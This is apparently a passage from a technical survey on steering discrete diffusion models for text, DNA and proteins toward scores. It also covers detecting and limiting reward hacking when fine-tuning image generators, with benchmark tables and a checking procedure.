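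A standard masked model never changes a token it has kept, but some newer models do. LLaDA2.1 edits tokens to speed up generation, and *Beyond Replacement* (2026) uses Levenshtein editing, which also allows insertions and deletions.

### What steering loses and gains

The scorer's gradient is hard to use with text because tokens can't change by small amounts. The exact probability of a finished text is also impractical to compute, as it is for an image, because the model can generate the same output in many ways. For example, six tokens filled in one at a time can be filled in 720 different orders.

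Each step of a diffusion model yields a draft of the whole output, which an ordinary scorer can rate without the rollouts that an autoregressive model needs. Early drafts are unreliable because they may contain inconsistencies that the finished text won't have. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of an unfinished DNA sequence by averaging the scores of several drafts. The error shrank steadily as the number of drafts rose from 5 to 50. Feeding the network's raw probabilities to the scorer instead left a clear error even in the last steps.

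### Reweighting the token probabilities

The one-step rule from the introduction multiplies the probability of each possible next state by exp(V/α). With L positions and K tokens to choose from, there can be Kᴸ next states, too many to add up. Dou and colleagues' method, GILC, approximates the change in value as a sum of separate contributions from each position. It can then adjust each position on its own:

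new probability of a token ∝ base probability · exp(g/α)

Here g estimates how much the average score would rise if that token were made more likely. Suppose the base probabilities of A, C, G and T at one position in a DNA sequence are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α = 1, and g is 1 for G and 0 for the others, the probability of G rises to 0.40.

If the scorer is differentiable, GILC gets g from a relaxation. One way to draw a token is to add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's log probability and pick the option with the largest total. This choice has no useful gradient, so GILC computes the gradient as if it had used a softmax, a smooth version of the same choice, while still giving the scorer real tokens. This gradient is biased but usable. GILC doesn't carry it back through the denoiser, as DPS does for images, because Dou and colleagues found this step numerically unstable.

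When the scorer has no gradient, GILC draws 20 drafts at each step and computes their advantages as GRPO does. Tokens that appear mostly in the better drafts get a positive g. With or without a gradient, GILC needs one denoiser call per step, while best-of-20 and SMC with 20 particles each need 20.

Adjusting each token separately works poorly when the score depends on a combination of tokens. A scorer that gives "New York" a high score and "New Angeles" a low one provides little guidance on either word until the other is in place. GILC also uses the plain average score instead of the soft value, so it doesn't sample the exact tilted distribution.

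### Adding particles

SMC needs little adaptation, because it only has to score drafts and copy the promising sequences. *VGAS* (Kim, 2026) combines SMC with GILC's guidance and makes two main changes. The first is to average the gradient over many noise draws that would have produced the same token, to make the gradient less noisy. The second is to adjust how strongly SMC selects by dividing the particles' score changes by their current spread. On three benchmarks, the differences between these score changes shrank by a factor of 4 to 28 during generation, so a fixed setting that suits the early steps hardly selects at all near the end.

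VGAS omits the usual correction for guided steps, so guidance and selection both raise the score. This tilts its output more strongly than the selection setting alone would produce. Because selection is adaptive, the exact target also depends on the path. VGAS is better suited to finding high-scoring sequences than to sampling at a chosen α.

Kim tested the method on two design tasks. In the first, a masked model writes 200-letter DNA sequences, and the score is their predicted activity in a liver cell line. A separate network, which never guides generation, predicts whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell. In the second task, the model writes an amino-acid sequence for a given protein shape. A design succeeds if one network predicts that it is stable and another predicts that it folds into that shape.

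| Method | DNA activity | Accessible DNA | Protein success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 | 2.0% | 33.9% |
| Best-of-N | 1.81 | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| SMC | 4.26 | 30.9% | 55.8% |
| DRAKES (fine-tuned) | 5.61 | 92.4% | 78.6% |
| GILC with gradient | 6.21 | 83.8% | 67.5% |
| VGAS without gradient | 6.96 | 93.9% | 69.7% |
| VGAS with gradient | 7.33 | 99.1% | 82.1% |

The DNA result is the strongest of 2026 among these methods, but the protein ranking is unsettled. In Dou and colleagues' own runs, GILC matched VGAS on proteins, at 82.4%, and reached 7.04 on DNA activity. VGAS also uses 20 particles, while GILC uses one sequence. VGAS's DNA was less typical of the base model than DRAKES's, and selection made the sequences more alike. This similarity showed up in the distance to the nearest neighbour but not in the benchmark's usual diversity measure, the average distance between pairs.

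Every figure in the table is a prediction by a trained network, and such predictions can be badly wrong. DRAKES fine-tunes the generator by sending the scorer's gradient back through relaxed tokens, with a KL penalty. When Dou and colleagues tested it without the penalty, a stability predictor not used in training still rated 100% of the proteins as stable. But a structure predictor revealed the problem, with only 34% of the proteins predicted to fold into the target shape, compared with 92% with the penalty.

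### An exact shortcut for binary data

Some discrete models use Gaussian noise. They represent each symbol as a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and treat the bits like pixels. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) shows that a program can steer these models toward a linear score b · x by changing only the denoiser's input and using its output as is.

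Let u = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise be the noisy bits, and set α = 1. Given u, the probability of a clean sequence x under the tilted distribution is proportional to

p(x) · exp(b · x) · exp(−‖u − √a · x‖² / (2(1 − a)))

Expanding the square gives a term in ‖u‖², which doesn't depend on x, and a term in ‖x‖², which always equals the number of bits. Both cancel when the probabilities are normalised. With k = √a/(1 − a), this leaves

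p(x) · exp(k · (u + b/k) · x)

The base model gives exactly this expression when its input is u + b/k. The same shift appears in the formula for linear scores on images. With binary data, only the product of k and the input matters, so the program can also rescale the input and compensate by giving the denoiser a different noise level.

For a single bit that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the base denoiser predicts tanh(k · u). When a = 0.5, k is about 1.41, so a noisy value of u = 0.2 gives a prediction of 0.28. For a tilt of b = 1, the program shifts the input from 0.2 to 0.91. The denoiser then predicts 0.86, which is correct under the tilt. An input of 1 with a = 0.47 gives the same prediction.

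A yes-or-no score is rarely linear in the bits, so McDonald and Bartlett add the score to the data as one more bit. Favouring "yes" is then a linear tilt on that bit. This is consistent with the hardness results for steering because the denoiser learns the difficult part, how the score relates to unfinished sequences, during training. It must be trained on data that already include the score, so the method can't steer an existing model toward a new goal.

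A trained network is also accurate only on inputs similar to those it saw in training, and a strong tilt makes the score bit far larger than usual. Rescaling brings the whole input back to a typical length but leaves that bit dominant. McDonald and Bartlett therefore stretch and shrink the bits at random during training. They ran only small tests, on a physics model with 12 variables, Sudoku puzzles and handwritten digits. The theory doesn't cover masked models. For those, *D-DOIT* (2026) steers a frozen DNA generator using only the values of the score, through a discrete version of the Doob h-transform.

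### Learning the tilted distribution without generating

Fine-tuning a masked model can avoid running the generator at all. Rector-Brooks, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Discrete Denoising Posterior Prediction*, start from any finished sequence x, mask some of its tokens to get s, and ask how likely the steered model should be to restore x. The tilted distribution gives the answer:

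log q(x | s) − log p(x | s) = (r(x) − V(s))/α

Their method, DDPP, minimises the squared difference between the two sides. In the introduction's example, output C has a score of 2, and the soft value after the shared opening is 1.36. With α = 1, the steered model should multiply C's probability from there by e^(2 − 1.36) ≈ 1.9, raising it from 0.25 to 0.48.

One denoiser call gives an approximate q(x | s), the product of the probabilities at the masked positions. This product leaves out dependence between positions, so a slower version follows intermediate steps. V(s) is unknown, so DDPP either estimates it by scoring several drafts or trains an extra output of the network to predict it. Neither way of obtaining V(s) needs the scorer's gradient. A third version uses the gradient and avoids V, but has to generate new samples.

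Rector-Brooks and colleagues used the version with the extra output to steer a protein model toward beta sheets, a common structural element. The predicted share of beta sheet rose from 11% to 44%, compared with 28% for best-of-10, and the structure predictor's confidence also rose. They then produced six designs in bacteria and could purify four, though yields were lower than for four known proteins. Much of the protein was in the insoluble part of the cells. The experiment shows that some designs can be made, but the researchers didn't measure their structure.

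A generator can also learn from its own search results. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) alternates between searching for high-scoring outputs during generation and training the model to produce them directly. On images, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 and an ImageReward of 0.95, compared with 6.83 and 0.27 for DDPO. On DNA, it offered a better trade-off between predicted activity and diversity than DRAKES or DDPO.

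### Estimating the probability of a text

Reinforcement learning and DPO both need log q(x), or at least its gradient. One substitute comes from the training loss. The program masks each token of the finished text with probability m, adds up the log probabilities that the network gives the masked tokens, and divides by m. The average of this result over all values of m and all masks is a lower bound on log q(x).

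A single estimate is very noisy. Suppose m = 0.5 and the mask hides "flew", "New" and "York". If the network gives each a probability of 0.5, the estimate is −4.2. If the mask hides "They", "to" and "York" instead, the network might give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.98, and the estimate would be −0.5.

Noise is particularly harmful in DPO because the estimates go inside log σ. As with Diffusion-DPO, the noise raises the average loss even when the estimates are correct on average. Using more masks per text reduces the noise, as does using the same masks for the steered and base models, because DPO uses only the difference between their estimates. Suppose the steered and base models' estimates are −40 and −42 with one mask, and −60 and −61 with another. With shared masks the differences are 2 and 1, but with different masks they could be 21 or −18. Diffusion-DPO similarly gives both models the same noisy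 image. LLaDA 1.5, listed in *SLIM-RL* (2026), is the best-known diffusion language model trained with variance-reduced preference optimisation.

For reinforcement learning, a faster shortcut is to hide the whole answer and read off every token's probability in one pass. *GDSD* (2026) notes that this does worse than estimates based on the bound. Another option is to record the path that produced the text and use its probability, as DDPO does for images. This gives a correct gradient if the calculation includes both the choice of which tokens to draw and the choice of which positions to keep at each step.

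Earlier path methods left out the choice of which positions to fill. Always keeping the tokens predicted with the most confidence gives no gradient for that choice, so *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* makes the choice random. In the simplest version, the chance of keeping a token is proportional to its probability, so a token with probability 0.9 is three times as likely to be picked first as one with probability 0.3. Training can then reward good orders, such as filling in "New" before "York".

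The table gives accuracy (%) for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, writing up to 512 tokens. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 79.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 40.4 |
| Preference pairs (LLaDA 1.5) | 81.9 | 35.8 | – | – |
| Whole answer hidden (d1) | 81.3 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
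| Likelihood bounds (SPG) | 84.5 | 41.8 | 41.1 | 50.8 |
| Path, tokens only (StepMerge) | 84.8 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 50.9 |
| Path, tokens and positions | 87.1 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 53.4 |

Including the positions added two to three points over the closest alternative on every test. These are the best reasoning results among the methods compared, but all the methods start from the same model, so the results are weak evidence of how good diffusion language models can get. The autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reached 74% on MATH500 after GRPO in Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' experiments, though those experiments used different settings.

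Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FEROM* that the score depends only on the finished text, so crediting the particular order in which tokens were filled in adds noise. They prove that averaging the gradient over all orders that could have produced the text leaves its expected value unchanged and never increases its variance. Different orders pass through the same partly filled texts, which reduces the computation. For six tokens, the 720 orders share only 64 sets of filled positions. With 256 tokens there are about 10⁷⁷ sets, so FEROM explores a few likely ones. In practice, it also uses only the token part of the gradient. With LLaDA and 256 tokens, it came first on MATH500 and HumanEval and second on GSM8K among methods with small computing budgets.

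### What carries over

Steering methods for masked models define a good update as language-model methods do, but take most of their other techniques from image diffusion. GRPO's advantages and DPO's comparisons work as before, but the likelihoods they use must be estimated. The image-diffusion technique of training on freshly noised copies of finished outputs carries over more directly, with masks replacing Gaussian noise. Methods for DNA models can also stay closer to those for images. For example, *Continuous Diffusion Transformers for Designing Synthetic Regulatory Elements* (2026) generates DNA with a continuous diffusion model and fine-tunes it with DDPO.

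For DNA and proteins, guidance with particles is the first method to try when the scorer is fast, since it matched or beat fine-tuning without training. Kim didn't test it on text. For reasoning with a rule-based checker, the evidence is stronger for path-based reinforcement learning.

| Method | Used before on | Change for masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Text and images | None |
| SMC | Text and images | Scores sampled drafts, so it needs no rollouts |
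| Gradient guidance | Images | Needs relaxed tokens and adjusts probabilities instead of pixels |
| Search for good starting noise | Images | No counterpart, because every sequence starts from the same blanks |
| Added noise in Flow-GRPO | Images | Unnecessary, because drawing tokens is already random |
| Training on re-noised outputs | Images | Masks replace Gaussian noise, as in DDPP |
| GRPO | Text and images | Uses estimated likelihoods or the recorded path |
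| DPO | Text and images | Uses estimated likelihoods, with shared masks to reduce noise |

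## Detecting overoptimised images and choosing safeguards

An image generator's score can keep rising during fine-tuning while its pictures get worse, often in ways people can see at a glance. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different scores affect the same generator, Janus-Pro. They trained it by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps per run and tracked eight measures of preference, image quality and match with the prompt.

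| Training score | What rose | What fell | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS, a preference score | HPS and the aesthetic score | Object detection and match with the prompt | Vivid, over-saturated colour |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | The detector's score | Preference, aesthetics and image quality | Simple scenes centred on the object |
| ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned as a judge | The judge's score | Preference, aesthetics and image quality | Simple scenes centred on the object |
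| HPS and the detector together | Both, moderately | Less than in the other runs | Still over-saturated |

In the HPS run, the measures collapsed soon after step 1,200. None of the runs trained on PickScore or two other general measures, and these three did not improve consistently in any run.

All four runs also produced distorted structures, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Janus-Pro generates an image token by token rather than by diffusion, so these failures don't depend on denoising. Diffusion models fail in similar ways. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports missing or simplified backgrounds after training on GenEval alone, sometimes very early in the run. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues also describe fine grid patterns, blank images and gigantic lettering from generators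 trained to render text.

### Most scorers miss distorted structures

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why training didn't remove the distortions. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible flaws. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the clean image, with ties counting as half.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
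|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

On 202 pairs, guessing would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS was therefore no better than chance, and the aesthetic score may slightly favour flawed images. The detector and the judge gave the same score to both images in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they favoured the clean image about three times in four, so they mostly missed the flaws rather than rewarding them. This is still a problem, because if a bent racket scores the same as a correct one, the score can't steer the generator towards the correct one.

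ArtifactReward, the researchers' own scorer, prompts a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The model's weights stay fixed. An automatic procedure rewrites the question based on the images the model misclassified, and keeps the versions that work best on about 200 labelled images. One version instructs the model to look for irregular lighting and blending errors but ignore deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be an overestimate.

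### What the artifact score changed

The researchers then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added to the original scores. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark.

| Training score | Realism, alone | Realism, with artifact score | Aesthetics, alone | Aesthetics, with artifact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
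| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made the images prettier but less realistic than the base model's. Adding the artifact score raised realism in every run, and the images matched the prompt as well as before or better. Aesthetic ratings fell in most runs, especially those that included HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, which would make the lower ratings a reasonable trade-off. However, they didn't ask people to compare the images, so it isn't known whether viewers would agree.

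With the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, however, every run beat the base model on realism, even without the artifact score. Realism rose from 0.355 to between 0.41 and 0.48. A weak generator can apparently gain more from an imperfect score than it loses to distortions.

### A checking procedure

These results suggest a way to check any fine-tuned image generator before using it:

1. **Score the images with models that played no part in training.** They should measure different things, such as content if the training score measured beauty. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, also count the share of images that beat the baseline on every score at once, since an average can rise while many images get worse in some respect. Their best model won 44% to 85% of comparisons on each of four scores, but only 17% of its images won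 on all four.
2. **Have people compare the images with the base model's, without knowing which is which.** Other scorers can share the training score's blind spots, as the test on flawed images showed. A vision-language judge is a cheaper substitute during training.
3. **Generate many images for each prompt from different random seeds.** Ordinary scorers rate each image in isolation, so they can't detect a generator that draws nearly the same picture every time. The average perceptual distance between pairs of images can.
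4. **Measure the distance from real images, or from the base model's images.** FID compares two sets of images through the average and spread of their features. *DeRaDiff* (2026) uses it to track shifts in contrast, vibrancy and colour in mildly, moderately and severely overoptimised models. Some distance is unavoidable, because a useful change also moves the distribution.
5. **Repeat these checks at several points in training.** A single late checkpoint can't show whether an earlier one was better. Comparisons between methods should use checkpoints with similar training scores, or the method that has learned least will look safest.

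In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each of several methods until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared the resulting models on other measures.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.51 | 0.92 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.90 | 95 | 0.601 |
| DPOK (with a KL penalty) | 5.96 | 0.79 | 63 | 0.643 |
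| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.68 | 101 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 1.00 | 49 | 0.653 |

The training scores are nearly equal, but the side effects differ greatly. SGPO, the researchers' own method, optimises the aesthetic score only in the middle denoising steps and pulls images toward the base model's output in the late steps. In a further test at several levels of optimisation, its images stayed good until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then also began to deteriorate.

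### Staying close to the base model

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard, and it prevents the worst failures. *PRDP* (2024) trained models on an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, using 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO without a KL penalty eventually produced similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, which includes the penalty, kept generating the requested animals.

The loss in score from the penalty can be small. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 23.41 without the penalty and 23.31 with it. The penalty also lowered the aesthetic score from 6.15 to 5.92 but slightly raised ImageReward, from 1.24 to 1.28. It usually slows training too, so *GARDO* (2025) applies it only to the roughly 10% of samples whose scores are most uncertain.

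Finding the right KL penalty strength takes more work. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) added a KL penalty to the gradient method DRaFT. A coefficient of 10 gave good images with the generator SDXL, but the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate training run of 32 GPU hours. DeRaDiff avoids some of these runs by approximating a different KL strength during generation. It can also partly undo overoptimisation in a finished model.

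Because the penalty for flow models compares velocities, it penalises changes to the denoising steps even if the finished images have the same distribution as before. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, keep this penalty but add a bonus that depends on the finished images. In one version, the bonus for image x is

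average distance from x to the steered model's other images − average distance from x to the base model's images

where each distance is raised to a fixed power. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.8, the image gets −0.5, because it resembles its siblings and looks unlike anything the base model would draw. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, it gets 0.1. The program adds the bonus to each image's advantage, so it needs no gradient from either the scorer or the distance. This version is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of the difference between two distributions. Another version rewards diversity alone, using a perceptual distance called DreamSim.

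The researchers built on RAM, the weighted-loss method, and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium until it scored 0.95 on GenEval. They then drew 64 images per prompt and measured drift as the FID between these images and the base model's.

| Method | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 0.109 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 0.155 |
| RAM, KL strength 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
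| RAM, KL strength 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| RAM, KL strength 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| RAM, KL strength 2, with MMD bonus | 111 | 0.200 |
| RAM, KL strength 2, with DreamSim bonus | 115 | 0.218 |

A stronger KL penalty reduced drift and preserved diversity up to a point, but at strength 4 RAM no longer reached 0.95. The bonuses preserved more diversity than any KL setting at which RAM did reach 0.95, and took only 3% to 9% more time per training step. The DreamSim bonus is closely related to the diversity measure in the table, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Even with the bonuses, the model lost more than a quarter of its original diversity.

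Another option is to limit the generator's drift by continuing to train it on real images, or on samples from the base model, while it learns from the score. Passaro and colleagues describe one such method, DDRL. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that DDRL can still reach 0.92 on GenEval, but argues that limiting drift isn't enough. The method it proposes is also designed to preserve the structure behind classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt during generation.

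### Balancing several scores

Adding a score for qualities the training score doesn't measure is often more effective than restraining the generator. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that training on HPS alongside GenEval brought back richer scenes while keeping the requested objects. But scores can conflict. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP's similarity score alone, it rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while two preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

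Ba and colleagues look for the Pareto frontier of each prompt instead of choosing weights for a sum of scores. An image is on the frontier if no other image for that prompt is at least as good on every score and better on one. Training moves the remaining images' scores toward those of the frontier. With this method, 48% of images beat the base model on both of the more reliable scores, compared with 26% to 30% for weighted sums of all four scores. Ten annotators preferred its images to those from one of the weighted sums 80% of the time, and to those from training on the single best score 61% of the time. The method also drops unreliable scores during training, so the gain doesn't come from the frontier alone.

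Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combined a preference score with checklists of what each prompt requires. They also examined 205 failures of their best early model, a version of FLUX.2-dev. Two recurring problems were garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealism in place of a requested style, such as a storybook illustration.

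The researchers built a detector for each problem and used the detectors as vetoes. If a detector finds garbled text in an image with a normalised preference score of 1.5, that score becomes 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. Images get no bonus for avoiding the flaw, so the generator can't raise its score just by satisfying the detector. With the researchers' own preference score, the model using vetoes beat the base model in 63% of comparisons, according to a Gemini judge. Adding the detectors' verdicts to the total as an ordinary score gave a win rate of only 53%.

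However, the model trained without any detectors had the same overall win rate, 64%. The two models failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights raised the win rate to 66%. In blind votes by users of the Arena website, the averaged model was rated 69 points above the base model, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. This is the strongest evidence for any of these safeguards, because the judges were people who had no part in the training. But it supports the recipe as a whole and doesn't show how much each part contributed.

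### Stopping early and updating the scorer

Even with early stopping, Ban and colleagues gained little from training on a preference score alone. The score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell, and the best of five checkpoints beat the base model only 51% of the time with their own scorer and 46% with PickScore. They chose each checkpoint using the same prompts as for the reported win rates, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

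A vision-language model can help decide when to stop training on a score. Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect images at regular intervals for early signs of collapse. If it found any, training returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued without the score responsible. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and the checks made up 0.4% of the training cost.

The evidence for updating the scorer with fresh labels is more indirect. Ban and colleagues found that the win rate rose from 54% with a scorer trained on 10,000 human votes to 61% with 100,000 and 64% with about 5.6 million. But those votes covered more than 100 generators, so the experiment tested the amount of data rather than its freshness. Wang and colleagues warn that a scorer and a generator that learn only from each other can learn the same shortcuts, so some of the new labels should come from people.

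Stopping early is the natural first safeguard because it needs only the checks a team should already be making. If the best checkpoint is still disappointing, the team should look at the checkpoint's failures and add a score or a veto for the most common ones. A distribution-based bonus is worth adding when users want several different images for the same prompt.

### Are gradient methods easier to hack?

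*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) suggested that direct access to the scorer's gradient makes methods such as DRaFT and ReFL more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient methods.

Kim and Sim (2026) provide some support for this idea in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They trace reward hacking in gradient methods to places where tiny changes to the image change the score sharply. Following the gradient there can raise the score without visibly improving the image. They flatten the score by slightly perturbing the generated images and the generator's weights, without retraining the scorer. Each perturbation reduced reward hacking, and combining them worked better. This shows that sharp gradients contribute to the problem, but not that methods without gradients are safer.

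Lee and colleagues, whose method alternates between search and training, make a more direct comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score and used the last DDPO and DRaFT checkpoints before overoptimisation.

| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | No | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
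| TDPO | No | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | Yes | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DRaFT lost about as much diversity as DDPO and less than TDPO, even though it reached a higher aesthetic score. Its ImageReward was the lowest, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. DAS also uses the gradient and reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT with no loss of diversity. DAS steers with particles instead of fine-tuning, so it isn't directly comparable with DRaFT, but its result shows that using the gradient doesn't have to damage the images.

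The results from PRDP also support this, since DDPO collapsed to similar images without using the score's gradient. Methods that use this gradient often raise the score faster, so they can look worse than policy-gradient methods after the same number of updates simply because they have optimised the score further. On the current evidence, how far a team pushes the score and what the score fails to measure matter more than whether the method uses its gradient.
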